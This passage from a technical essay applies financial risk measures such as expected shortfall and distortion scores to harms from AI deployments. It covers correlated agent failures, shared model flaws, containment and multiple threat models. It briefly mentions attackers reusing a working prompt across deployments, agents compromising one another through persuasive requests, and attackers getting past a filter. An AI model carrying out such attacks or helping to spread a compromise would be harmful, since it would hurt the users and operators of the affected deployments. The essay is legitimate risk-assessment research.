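Abhishek and colleagues prefer the logarithmic scale because it separates models that all score near 1 on the other scale. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B have ES values of 7.934 and 8.397 on the logarithmic scale, but both have 0.998 on the other. But Abhishek and colleagues also say that both scales are meaningful only as orderings. If so, a quantile has a firm meaning but an average over the worst 5% of responses does not.

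The same difficulty affects severity bands. According to Murray and colleagues, Anna Wisakanto and colleagues propose bands that run from marginal to globally catastrophic harm, each spanning orders of magnitude. Such bands are useful when nobody can estimate harm more precisely. An evaluator who numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on and averages the numbers is using a roughly logarithmic scale, in which going from $1 million to $10 million counts as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. It would be safer to give each band a representative amount of harm, or a low and a high amount, and score those amounts.

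Logarithmic harms also give the wrong total when added. If two deployments each cause a harm of 999, each has a logarithmic harm of 3. These add to 6, the value for a single harm of 999,999, whereas the real total of 1,998 has a logarithmic harm of 3.3. A regulator who thinks large disasters are disproportionately bad can use a curved scale, but has to add the harms in their original unit before applying the curve to the total.

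### Harms without a common unit

The cyber models measure harm only in dollars, although Murray and colleagues point out that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, or deaths. Nagaraj and Lee reject using a single unit. An AI agent might lose money, expose customer records and break a regulation in the same session, and they argue that no exchange rate between these harms is defensible. In their view, anyone who sets a constant rate is making a value judgement without making it explicit.

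They also argue that AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's capital. A bank can hold a dollar against each dollar it might lose. An AI developer instead has containment, which consists of human review, limits on what an agent can reach, and ways of undoing its actions. Review capacity cannot replace the ability to undo an action, and each extra unit of containment removes an uncertain and usually shrinking amount of harm. In their simulation, the first unit of review lowers VaR at 0.99 by $4,056 and the last by $589. Some harm is also irreversible, such as a leak of secret data, which money held in reserve cannot undo.

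Nagaraj and Lee therefore define risk as a set instead of a number: the set of all combinations of containment measures that make a deployment acceptable. A deployment is acceptable if ES for each type of harm is below that type's own limit and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe is below a separate limit. They first ran the simulation with VaR in place of ES. About 53% of the combinations were acceptable, but below a minimum amount of review, no amount of reversibility was enough. When they replaced VaR with ES for financial loss and kept the same $2,500 limit, no combination of review and reversibility was acceptable, because ES included the irrevocable transfers, typically of about $80,000, that the agents could still occasionally make. Only removing the agents' ability to make such transfers would bring ES below the limit.

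A set can express that two safeguards do not substitute for each other, which one number cannot. But a distortion score remains useful despite the argument about capital. The constant-shift property does not require containment to remove a fixed amount of harm, so an evaluator can estimate the distribution of harm with containment in place and score that distribution. For irreversible harm, the score is no longer the size of a deposit that would cover the damage, as it is in Majumdar and Pavone's robot example, but it can still rank deployments or be compared with a limit.

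The lack of a common unit is the harder problem. One way to handle it is to report a separate score for each type of harm. Nagaraj and Lee already do this within their set, since each ES limit applies a distortion measure to one type. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that established standards call for comparable scales across risks but do not require a single value. They found little research on risk measures for advanced AI and leave open whether one measure or several would work better.

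Separate scores don't reflect whether different harms coincide. Suppose a deployment has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of one type of harm and a 1% chance of causing $100 million of another. ES at 0.99 is $100 million for each type, whether or not the harms coincide. But ES of their total is $200 million if both harms always happen in the same year and $100 million if they never do. Separate scores also can't rank two deployments when each is worse on a different type of harm.

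Another reply is to state the exchange rate between deaths and money openly. Governments already put a money value on reducing the risk of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The regulator often doesn't need an exact rate. Suppose ES is 2 deaths and $10 million for one deployment, and 1 death and $50 million for another. Suppose also that deaths and financial losses rise and fall together within each deployment. If a death counts as v million dollars, the combined scores are 2v + 10 and v + 50, so the first deployment is worse whenever v is above 40. The regulator only has to decide whether a death counts as more or less than $40 million, and can publish that threshold so that others can disagree with it.

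Nagaraj and Lee would answer that under a single score, whatever the exchange rate, enough savings elsewhere could always justify a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. Their separate limit on catastrophes rules this out. But setting limits still puts an implicit price on harm. Their method calculates how much containment costs would fall if a limit were relaxed by one unit, and whoever keeps the limit where it is has judged that preventing that unit of harm is worth at least that much. A reasonable arrangement would be one score for harms that the regulator is willing to trade against each other, at published exchange rates, and separate limits for the rest.

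### Pooling results, adding harms and averaging scores

Even with an agreed unit of harm, several methods can combine many deployments into one number, and they measure different things. Suppose deployment A causes 100 units of harm with probability 0.04 and deployment B causes none.

| Calculation | ES at 0.99 | ES at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Score the total harm, A + B | 100 | 80 |
| Add the two scores | 100 | 80 |
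| Score the average harm, (A + B)/2 | 50 | 40 |
| Average the two scores | 50 | 40 |
| Score the pooled results | 100 | 40 |

Pooling puts equal numbers of results from A and B into one list. Harm is 100 in 4% of A's results and in none of B's, so it is 100 in 2% of the list. ES at 0.99 is the average of the worst 1% of the list, which is 100. Averaging the harm from A and B within each possible year gives a lower ES. In 4% of years A causes 100 and B causes 0, so the average is 50 and ES at 0.99 is 50.

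The pooled score describes one of the two deployments picked at random, so it would suit a customer who does not know which one they will be given. A regulator who wants to limit harm to the public needs the total harm from both deployments, because they run in the same year. At level 0.99 the pooled score happens to equal the score of the total, but at 0.95 it is half as large.

B's harm never varies, so A and B are comonotonic, and comonotonic additivity requires the score of their total harm to equal the sum of their scores, as it does in the table. Halving every harm halves the score, so the score of their average harm must also equal the average of their scores. None of the four conditions requires the score of the pooled list to equal that sum or average, so the pooled score of 100 at level 0.99 is consistent with all four.

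Pooling corresponds to the coin toss in expected utility theory's axiom, and averaging to the half shares in Yaari's. For any concave h, the results always come in the same order:

ρ(pooled results) ≥ ½ρ(A) + ½ρ(B) ≥ ρ(½A + ½B)

The left-hand inequality holds because the survival function of the pooled results is the average of the two survival functions, and h is concave, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values. The right-hand inequality is subadditivity. If h(s) = s, all three quantities are equal, so an evaluator who has only used means may never have had to distinguish them.

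A developer can improve a pooled or average score without reducing harm. ES at 0.95 for A alone is 80. Adding the harmless deployment B halves both the pooled score and the average score to 40, while the score of the total stays at 80. At level 0.99, it takes more harmless deployments to lower the pooled score, but with seven alongside A it falls to 50.

Pooled results also don't reflect growth in the number of deployments. If a thousand deployments each have the same harm distribution as X, their pooled results have that distribution too, so ES at 0.95 is $20.8 million however many copies there are. The total harm across the thousand deployments has a mean of $1,090 million, so its ES must lie between $1,090 million and $20,800 million, the sum of the separate scores.

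Limits on single sessions have the same weakness. In their simulation, Nagaraj and Lee first allow an irreversible catastrophe in at most one session in 1,000. They point out that a service with a million sessions a year could stay within this limit and still cause 1,000 catastrophes. Human review alone cannot bring the simulated rate below about 0.00066 per session, which meets the limit but would mean about 660 catastrophes a year for the same service. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that protection has to come from making the action impossible, not from lowering the permitted rate.

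Adding harms takes more information than pooling results. To pool results, an evaluator needs only each deployment's distribution and how many results to take from each. The distribution of the total also depends on which harms occur in the same year. Current work, including the nine cyber models, is far from supplying this information. Murray and colleagues say they gave up breadth to model each scenario in detail, and they offer no figure for total risk. If a set of scenarios covered all possible harm without overlapping, their expected losses would add up to the expected total, but the sum of their ES scores would give only an upper limit on the total's ES.

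For the thousand copies of X, that upper limit is about 19 times the lower one. If the copies failed independently, the total would be near the bottom of the range. Sharing a model raises the total, and Nagaraj and Lee prove that the tail risk per deployment from a common flaw does not shrink as the number of deployments grows.

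## Dependence between deployments of the same model

The total's score falls somewhere between its limits, depending on how often the deployments do harm in the same year, which cannot be calculated from their separate scores. In the earlier example, two deployments each have a 4% chance of causing a $100 million loss, so each has a VaR of 0 and an ES of $80 million at level 0.95. The table gives the scores of their total, in millions of dollars, under three joint patterns of loss. Each deployment's chance of causing a loss is 4% in all three.

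| Joint pattern | Chance of exactly one loss | Chance of two losses | VaR at 0.95 | ES at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses never coincide | 8% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Losses are independent | 7.68% | 0.16% | 100 | 103.2 |
| Losses always coincide | 0 | 4% | 0 | 160 |

The first two rows show the failure of subadditivity described earlier. VaR is lowest in the third row, where both losses always occur in the same 4% of years. All of the losses then lie beyond the 95% quantile, where they don't affect VaR. A developer subject to a VaR limit could therefore lower its score by making its deployments more likely to fail together. ES rises as the losses become more likely to coincide, and it cannot exceed 160, the sum of the separate scores.

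### Why the sum is an upper limit

Embrechts and Wang (2015), in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, call subadditivity the key property that distinguishes ES from VaR. A short proof starts from the fact that ES at level τ is the highest average harm over any event with probability 1 − τ. Let A be the event with that probability in which the total X + Y is largest. Then

ES(X + Y) = E[X | A] + E[Y | A] ≤ ES(X) + ES(Y)

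The inequality holds because A is only one of the events over which X and Y could each be averaged. In the independent case above, A contains the 0.16% of years with two losses and another 4.84% with one. It leaves out the remaining years with one loss, nearly 3% of all years, which is why the total's score is 103.2 instead of 160.

Every concave distortion measure is a weighted average of ES at different levels, by the theorem of Kusuoka described earlier. Averaging the inequality over those levels with the same weights gives

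ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

for any concave h, and the argument extends to any number of deployments. The limit is useful only if the separate scores are finite, which fails for harms with an infinite mean.

The two sides are equal for ES when A contains the worst outcomes of both X and Y. Comonotonic harms meet this condition at every level τ, so they reach the upper limit for every concave h.

### Harms that share their worst years

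ES at a single level can be additive even when harms are not comonotonic. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, Wang and Zitikis (2020) define a tail event of a harm as an event in which the harm is always at least as large as it is outside the event. They prove that ES at level τ is additive for a set of harms exactly when the harms share a tail event with probability 1 − τ. Harms share such an event at every level exactly when they are comonotonic.

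Suppose a flaw in a shared model has a 5% chance of being exploited in a given year, and each of two deployments then causes a loss of $100 million. In other years, each has an independent 10% chance of causing a loss of $1 million. The years in which the flaw is exploited are the worst 5% for both deployments, so ES at 0.95 is $100 million for each and exactly $200 million for the total. The two ES values add up to the total even though the losses are not comonotonic, since in some years only the first deployment causes the small loss and in others only the second does.

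ES at 0.90 also includes some of the ordinary years. It is 50.5 for each deployment and 100.6 for the total, slightly less than the sum of 101. With a measure that uses all levels, the total also scores slightly less than the sum. For h(s) = √s, the total scores 45.00 and the separate scores add up to 45.04.

Wang and Zitikis use the shared tail event to argue for ES. They imagine a regulator who has a stress event in mind, such as a financial crisis, and gives no diversification discount to a portfolio whose parts all suffer their worst losses in that event. They prove that ES is the only measure that meets this requirement together with monotonicity, law invariance and a continuity condition, provided that a guaranteed loss of 1 scores 1. Under other coherent measures, the discount usually disappears only when dependence is stronger. Under the dual power transform, known in finance as MINVAR,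 it disappears only for comonotonic harms.

A regulator worried about a common shock might find this requirement attractive. In the example, though, the square root's discount is less than 0.1% of the score, because nearly all the harm comes from the shared event. This discount seems a small drawback in a measure that, unlike ES at 0.99, distinguishes deployment X from deployment Y in the earlier tables.

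Wang and Zitikis do not expect shared tail events to be common in financial data, but they give one example. In 2009, the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the Dow Jones index had the same six worst trading days, about 2.4% of the year's total, although the indices were not comonotonic over the whole year. They also show that when harms share a tail event at the VaR's level, the VaR of the total harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. VaR can therefore fail to be subadditive only when the harms' worst years do not all coincide, as in the first two rows of the opening table.

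### How often copies of a model fail together

Measurements of joint failure in AI agents are recent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports results from 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. An agent failed if it broke any hard rule for its task, and ordinary code, rather than another model, checked for violations.

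The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second agent was another copy of the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same company in 6,000, and a model from a different company in the rest. The table gives the failure rates and the joint rate expected under independence. The last column, calculated from the published counts, places the joint rate on a scale where 0% is its value under independence and 100% is its value under comonotonicity.

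| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Distance towards comonotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 96% |
| Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 84% |

With two copies of the same model, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those (90%). A backup copy would therefore have rescued few of the failures. One benefit of dependence is that it leaves more missions with no failure at all. At least one agent failed on 40% of missions, compared with 62% if failures were independent.

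Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the three conditions mainly by the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first does not. Their estimates were about 784 for the same model, 131 for the other model from the same company and 107 for the model from a different company. Changing the model reduced the association in all six comparisons, which covered the handoff and two other arrangements of agents. Whether the different model came from the same company or another one had no consistent effect. Even an odds ratio of 107 is very high, so some missions were probably hard for all the models.

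A handoff alone could produce joint failures, because a bad answer from the first agent spoils the second agent's input. But copies of the same model still failed together more often than different models did in the two other arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's output. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tracked a pair of agents that ran the same model in every condition. That pair's dependence did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, so differences between test runs are an unlikely explanation. The experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more or less capable one.

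### How close this is to comonotonicity

Two failures are comonotonic if one of the agents never fails alone. Here the second copy failed alone on 52 missions and the first on 189, so the failures are close to comonotonic but not exactly so. Suppose each failure causes one unit of harm, and take the dual power transform with k = 2, h(s) = 1 − (1 − s)². The chance of at least one failure is 0.394 + 0.372 − 0.363 = 0.403, so the score of the total is

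h(0.403) + h(0.363) = 1.2378

The separate scores add up to h(0.394) + h(0.372) = 1.2384. If the agents had failed independently at the same rates, the score for the total would have been 1.127. Adding the scores is therefore almost exactly right here, whereas assuming independence would give a score 9% too low.

For this h, the gap between the sum of the scores and the score of the total is always twice the product of the two agents' chances of failing alone. Here it is 2 × 0.031 × 0.009 = 0.0006. The gap is zero exactly when one of those chances is zero, which is the condition for comonotonicity. For Mistral and Gemma, the gap is only about 0.3% of the score, even though the models come from different companies.

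In a smaller test, Bhardwaj and colleagues used Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral as the second. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and Mistral failed on the same 33 and 80 others. The failures are therefore comonotonic within the sample, although both agents failed on only 29% of the missions that either failed, and the correlation is about 0.53. With so few failures by Grok, this pattern could easily be luck, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not conclude that a failure by the first agent always makes the second fail.

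These small gaps should not be assumed to hold for catastrophic harm. The agents failed on more than a third of missions, and k = 2 adds little weight to the tail, so even complete independence lowers the score by only 9%. With a 4% chance of loss and ES at 0.95, moving from comonotonicity to independence lowers the score by 36%.

### From shared missions to shared years

The experiment also measured whether two agents fail on the same mission, but a risk score depends on whether two deployments do harm in the same year. Suppose two copies of a model each handle 6,000 missions, all drawn independently, and the model's failure rate is known. Their yearly totals are then independent, however similar the copies are, because the copies share no missions.

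Yearly totals become dependent across deployments if the same problem affects many of them, for example when an attacker finds a prompt that works and reuses it everywhere. They also become dependent if nobody knows the model's failure rate in advance. If that rate could be 1% or 3%, every deployment will have more failures than expected if it is 3% and fewer if it is 1%, even if no two deployments receive the same prompt.

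In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), researchers at the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, used ordinary prediction tasks to measure both kinds of dependence. They trained different types of model on the same data. When these models predicted house prices in California, every pair had positively correlated errors, with correlations above 0.7 among three of the types. Eight versions of one type, each trained with a different input variable left out, also had moderately to strongly correlated errors.

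Li and colleagues then fine-tuned several foundation models, large pre-trained models that developers adapt to particular tasks, on four image datasets and four text datasets. Foundation models with low error rates on one image dataset tended to have low error rates on the others. Among the text tasks, the pattern was weaker for sorting news articles than for judging sentiment or emotion. This is closer to an unknown failure rate shared by many deployments, because a weak foundation model leads to more errors in every product built on it. But the correlations come from a handful of foundation models, and the researchers kept the training sets small and did not try to maximise accuracy. Their largest language models had about 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved a dangerous capability.

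### A flaw that every deployment shares

Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, which makes the total loss across a large pool of policies predictable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that reliance on a few foundation models is the one truly new obstacle to insuring AI, because a failure in one model could cause claims from many customers at once. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that spread across many of their customers.

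Nagaraj and Lee put this in a formula. In their model, the harm from deployment k has a shared part and a private part:

Lₖ = M × B + ξₖ

B is 1 if a common shock occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the harm that the shock causes in each deployment. The private harms ξₖ are independent of the shock and of one another, with the same distribution and mean μ. (Nagaraj and Lee let the effect of the shock vary between deployments, as long as it averages M.)

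As the number of deployments grows, the average private harm approaches μ, by the law of large numbers. The shock is the same for every deployment, so averaging does not change it, and the average harm approaches M × B + μ. If p is at most 1 − τ, the worst 1 − τ share of years contains every year with a shock, so the shock occurs in a fraction p/(1 − τ) of those years. The ES of the average harm therefore approaches

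M × p/(1 − τ) + μ

With the illustrative values M = 1, p = 0.03, τ = 0.95 and μ = 0.15, this is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The expected harm per deployment is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Adding more deployments does not bring ES below 0.75. In a simulation with 2,048 deployments, ES was 0.752. Without the shock, ES would fall towards the mean private harm of 0.15 as deployments were added.

The same reasoning works for any continuous h if the harms are bounded. The limit is M × h(p) + μ, so the distortion applies only to the shared part, and the private part contributes its mean. With h(s) = √s, the limit is 0.17 + 0.15 = 0.32.

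As in the earlier example of a shared flaw, these harms are not comonotonic, because each deployment's private harm varies separately. If they were comonotonic, adding deployments would not lower the score per deployment. With the exponential distribution that Nagaraj and Lee use for private harm, ES at 0.95 is 0.98 for one deployment. Pooling many deployments lowers the score per deployment to 0.75, and the whole reduction comes from private harm. Adding the separate scores would overstate the total by about 30%.

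A developer or regulator could reduce the shared part by spreading the deployments over several models. Suppose half the deployments use one model and half use another, and each model has an independent 3% chance of a shock. The limit for ES falls from 0.75 to 0.66. With ten such models, it falls to 0.32. Assuming independence is optimistic, since the agents running Mistral and Gemma failed together more than twice as often as independent agents would have.

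### Deployments that affect one another

Using different models also does not remove dependence that arises from interaction. Nagaraj and Lee extend their model by adding to each agent's harm a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm, as if the agent partly copied them. This divides the average harm by 1 − λ, so with λ = 0.5 both the expected harm and the limit for ES double. If there is no common shock and λ is constant, the average harm in a large group is higher but still settles at a fixed value, so the interaction creates no tail risk.

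The result changes if agents copy one another more under stress. Suppose every agent uses a different model and no two share a flaw, but λ is 0 in ordinary years and 0.8 in the 3% of years that are stressful. If the mean private harm is 0.15, the average harm approaches 0.15 in ordinary years and 0.75 in stressful ones as the number of agents grows. Its mean across all years is then 0.168 and its ES at 0.95 is 0.51, and adding more agents does not reduce either.

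Whether AI agents behave this way is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment in which language models playing a trading game followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human finance professionals. The models copied others more when they were told to maximise profit and copying was profitable. No experiment has tested whether they copy more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee describe this part of their model as a conjecture.

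One compromised agent can also compromise others, through shared tools or by sending them persuasive requests. In a large random network, an outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If the average is two, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the agents into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak from one starting point to about 5% of all agents, but an attacker who can start in every group avoids that limit.

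### Limits when the dependence is unknown

An evaluator may know each deployment's distribution of harm but have little idea how the harms coincide. For a concave h, the worst-case score of the total harm is then the sum of the separate scores. *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) notes that the worst case for VaR generally has no formula. But VaR never exceeds ES at the same level, so the VaR of the total is at most the sum of the separate ES scores, whatever the dependence (Rüschendorf, 2024).

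That limit is nearly attainable when there are many deployments. Suppose 100 deployments each have a 4% chance per year of causing a $100 million loss, and all the losses fall in the same 5.06% of years. In each of those years, 79 randomly chosen deployments cause the loss. Each deployment has a VaR of 0 at level 0.95, but the VaR of the total is $7,900 million, just below the $8,000 million sum of the ES scores. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) proves that, for identically distributed harms, the worst-case VaR per deployment approaches ES as the number of deployments grows.

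A low correlation between deployments doesn't rule out a large joint loss. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers who each have a 1% chance of default, with correlations below 0.1. The worst-case VaR at 0.999 is 50 times the VaR calculated assuming that a once-in-a-thousand-years event has not yet occurred.

These figures arise if all 1,000 borrowers default in a crisis, which has a probability just above 0.1% in any year, and otherwise default independently, each with a probability of about 0.9%. The correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is then about 0.099. The 99.9% quantile is 20 defaults in years without a crisis, but 1,000 when crisis years are included. A few decades of records would probably contain no crisis, so the defaults would look independent. Failures across a thousand deployments of a model could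 also look independent if nobody has yet found the model's one serious flaw.

Measuring how the outcomes of each pair of deployments are related narrows the estimate of how likely all of them are to fail together, but does not fix it. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three agents that each succeed with probability 60%, where any two both succeed with probability 46.5%. These figures are consistent with any probability from 13% to 27% that all three fail. Under a common statistical model, in which one shared normal variable drives all the dependence, the probability would be 20%.

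Fitting such a model can give false confidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose successes matched the model for each agent and each pair, but not for all three together. They used the fitted model to calculate a lower limit for the chance that all three succeed, which should have been correct 95% of the time. It was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

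Their alternative is to search every joint pattern consistent with the measured rates and report the worst case. Four agents running the same model all succeeded on 53% of missions, but data on single agents and pairs guaranteed a joint success rate of only 25%. Adding data on groups of three raised this to 41%. Without any data on joint outcomes, the guarantee is zero whenever four agents have an average success rate of 75% or less.

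The same search could give an upper limit on a distortion score. If each harm has finitely many possible values, the unknowns are the probabilities of the joint outcomes, and the measured rates are linear constraints on them. For a concave h, the score is a concave function of those probabilities, so standard optimisation methods can find its maximum. If each deployment either fails or does not, each added deployment doubles the number of joint outcomes, so a thousand deployments would require simplifying the problem. If every failure causes the same harm, an evaluator could work with the number of failures alone, which has 1,001 possible values.

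## When comonotonic additivity breaks or is the wrong requirement

Two deployments' failures are seldom exactly comonotonic. Comonotonic additivity then does not apply, but a distortion measure can still score the total harm, so this is not a reason to reject the measure. Two other problems are more serious. First, an evaluator may have good reason to use a rule that is not a distortion measure, such as taking the highest expected harm under several threat models. Under such a rule, the scores of comonotonic harms may not add up to the score of their total. Second, additivity may be undesirable, because harms that occur together can do more damage than they would separately.

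### Harms that compound

Suppose an attack through either of two deployments would send 10 people to a hospital with 15 free beds, and the harm is the number of people left without a bed. Either attack alone leaves nobody without a bed, but both together leave 5. If both attacks happen in the same 5% of years, expected shortfall at the 0.95 level is 0 for each deployment alone and 5 for the two together. A regulator who scored the deployments separately would see no reason to refuse either.

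A defender of the axiom can reply that additivity applies to harm, and that demand for beds is not harm. Let D₁ and D₂ be the numbers of patients. They are comonotonic, and their ES values add to 20 as they should. The harm, L(D₁ + D₂) with L(d) = max(d − 15, 0), is a single random quantity that any distortion measure can score. On this view, the mistake was to treat the total harm as the sum of the harms each deployment would cause alone.

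The reply seems right about how to score the total, but it means a regulator can no longer score deployments separately and add the results, which was the practical benefit of the axiom. The sum of the separate scores is no longer even an upper limit on the total score. The regulator also has no obvious way to divide the 5 between the deployments, since whichever one it approves second appears to cause all of it.

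An upper limit does survive in another form. If L is convex, so that each extra patient adds at least as much harm as the one before, and h is concave, then

ρ(L(D₁ + D₂)) ≤ ∫₀¹ L(q₁(u) + q₂(u)) dg(u)

where q₁ and q₂ are the quantile functions of D₁ and D₂. The right-hand side is the score when the demands are comonotonic. Comonotonic demands have the largest total in the increasing convex order, and applying an increasing convex L preserves that order. The evaluator therefore needs to know the hospital's capacity and each deployment's distribution of demand, but not how the attacks coincide. In the example the limit is 5. If the attacks were independent, both would happen in only 0.25% of years and the score would be 0.25. The argument does not work for an L that levels off, such as a cap on total harm.

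The reply also depends on where the curve in L comes from. Other people can check a curve based on the number of beds in a hospital, but not one drawn to make large disasters count for more. Majumdar and Pavone warn that reshaping a robot's costs to make it more cautious can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour. An evaluator could avoid this by curving L only where there is evidence that harms compound, and using h to represent attitudes to risk.

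When an attacker needs several capabilities in sequence, their effects multiply instead of adding. Suppose one capability determines how many systems an attacker reaches and another determines the damage to each. In 99% of years the attacker reaches 1 system and does $1,000 of damage. In the other 1% the attacker reaches 100 systems and does $100,000 of damage to each, or $10 million in all. With h(s) = √s, the number of systems scores 10.9 and the damage per system scores $10,900. Multiplying these scores gives about $119,000, but the total damage scores about $1 million.

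Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the scores of the logarithms add. With damage in thousands of dollars, each factor's base-10 logarithm scores 0.2, and the total of 0.4 converts back to only about $2,500. The total is this low because the logarithm shrinks the catastrophic loss before the distortion function h can give it extra weight. So an evaluator has to work out the harm from the whole sequence and score that, which favours end-to-end tests, such as AISI's cyber ranges, over separate scores for each skill.

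### Several threat models

So far the evaluator has had one probability for each event. Suppose instead that two threat models are plausible. A regulator is considering a filtered and an unfiltered deployment of the same AI model. The filtered deployment fails only when the unfiltered one does, so their failures are comonotonic. Each failure causes one unit of harm. Under the first threat model, attackers know how to get past the filter, and both deployments fail with probability 0.2. Under the second, there are more attackers but the filter stops most of them, so the filtered deployment fails with probability 0.1 and the unfiltered one with probability 0.4.

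A cautious evaluator might score each deployment by its highest expected harm under either threat model, which gives 0.2 for the filtered deployment and 0.4 for the unfiltered one. The expected total is 0.4 under the first threat model and 0.5 under the second, so its score is 0.5, but additivity would require 0.6. A score of 0.6 would require assuming that the filter is useless in one calculation and effective in the other. Additivity looks like the wrong requirement here, because no threat model is the worst for both deployments.

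*Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) studies scores that depend on the distribution of harm under each of several models. The table applies four such scores to the example, using expected harm in place of ES to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Rule | Filtered | Unfiltered | Sum | Score of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the expected harms | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
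| Highest expected harm | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Highest quantile at each level, then averaged | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected larger of two independent draws, one per model | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the highest expected harm is not comonotonically additive. The third rule is additive because it uses the worse model separately at each quantile level. It is the Choquet integral for a capacity that gives every event its highest probability. Aldalbahi and Grigorova (2025) note in *The randomly distorted Choquet integrals with respect to a G-randomly distorted capacity* that this integral generally differs from the highest expectation, as it does here.

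Wang and Ziegel prove the same pattern for ES. Taking the highest ES across models gives a coherent score that is generally not comonotonically additive. Averaging ES across models gives a score with both properties, as does taking ES of the largest of several independent draws, one from each model. Taking the highest quantile across models at each tail level, then averaging over the tail, gives a score that is comonotonically additive but generally not subadditive. The same is true of the highest VaR across models.

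Losing subadditivity matters when threat models make different assumptions about how failures depend on each other. Suppose two deployments each have a 0.2 probability of failure under each of two models. Under the first model they always fail together, and under the second they never do. The highest probability of at least one failure is 0.4, from the second model, and the highest probability of two failures is 0.2, from the first. The highest-quantile rule adds these and gives the total a score of 0.6, even though the expected total is 0.4 under either model and the separate scores also add up to 0.4.

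Wang and Ziegel also characterise every rule of this kind that is monotone and comonotonically additive and has the constant-shift property. Each one is a Choquet integral in which the weight on an event depends on its probability under each model. This relaxes law invariance and lets an evaluator give more weight to events on which the models disagree. Under the independent-draws rule, an event with probability 0.25 under both models has weight 0.4375, while an event with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 has weight 0.46, even though its average probability is also 0.25. This rule is the best of the four for an evaluator who wants additivity, subadditivity and some caution about disagreement, but it is also the harshest. It gives the unfiltered deployment a score of 0.52, which is higher than the deployment's expected harm under either model.

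Banking rules already combine several models. Under the Basel Committee's formula for market risk, as Wang and Ziegel describe it, a bank calculates ES at 0.975 using the most severe 12-month period on record, in effect taking the highest ES across models fitted to different periods. It then averages the ES of the whole portfolio with the sum of the ES values for separate classes of risk. The sum treats those classes as comonotonic. For the two independent deployments that each had a 4% chance of causing a $100 million loss, the corresponding figures were $103.2 million and $160 million, which average to $131.6 million. A regulator who is unsure how failures coincide could use the same average, but its equal weights are a convention.

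### Repeated assessment

Regulators may review a deployment several times as evidence comes in. A sequence of scores is time-consistent if, whenever one deployment is sure to score at least as high as another at the next review, it also scores at least as high today. Equivalently, applying today's score to a harm gives the same result as applying it to the harm's score at the next review.

ES fails this test, as in the earlier robot example. Suppose a review in June will reveal which of two equally likely situations a deployment is in. In one, it will certainly cause a $50 million loss. In the other, it has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million loss and otherwise causes none. ES at 0.90 will be $50 million in June in either situation. Today, however, the worst 10% of outcomes consists of a 2.5% chance of losing $100 million and a 7.5% chance of losing $50 million, so ES is $62.5 million.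 If the limit is $55 million, the regulator would refuse the deployment today, knowing that it will pass in June whatever the review finds.

Scoring one stage at a time, as Majumdar and Pavone recommend, removes the inconsistency. Today's score is the ES of the two possible June scores, and since both are $50 million, it is also $50 million. But without the June review, the same distribution of harm would score $62.5 million, so the score depends on when information arrives as well as on how much harm is likely.

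Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, argue that such a dependence is reasonable. They replace law invariance with a weaker condition, which requires two harms to have the same score only when their distributions match and information about them arrives in the same way. They prove that the time-consistent measures meeting the weaker condition are exactly those that apply a law-invariant measure one stage at a time, provided that the measures satisfy a continuity condition and give any possible harm a positive score.

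Stage-by-stage scoring can be very severe, though. Suppose a $100 million loss requires a 5% event before the review and another 5% event after it. The loss has a probability of 0.25%, and its ES at 0.95 is $5 million. If the first event has happened by the review, which has a 5% chance, ES at that point is the full $100 million. Today's ES of the review score is therefore also $100 million, twenty times the ES of the loss scored directly. Attacks that need several steps have this structure, so adding reviews could raise their scores without any change in the danger.

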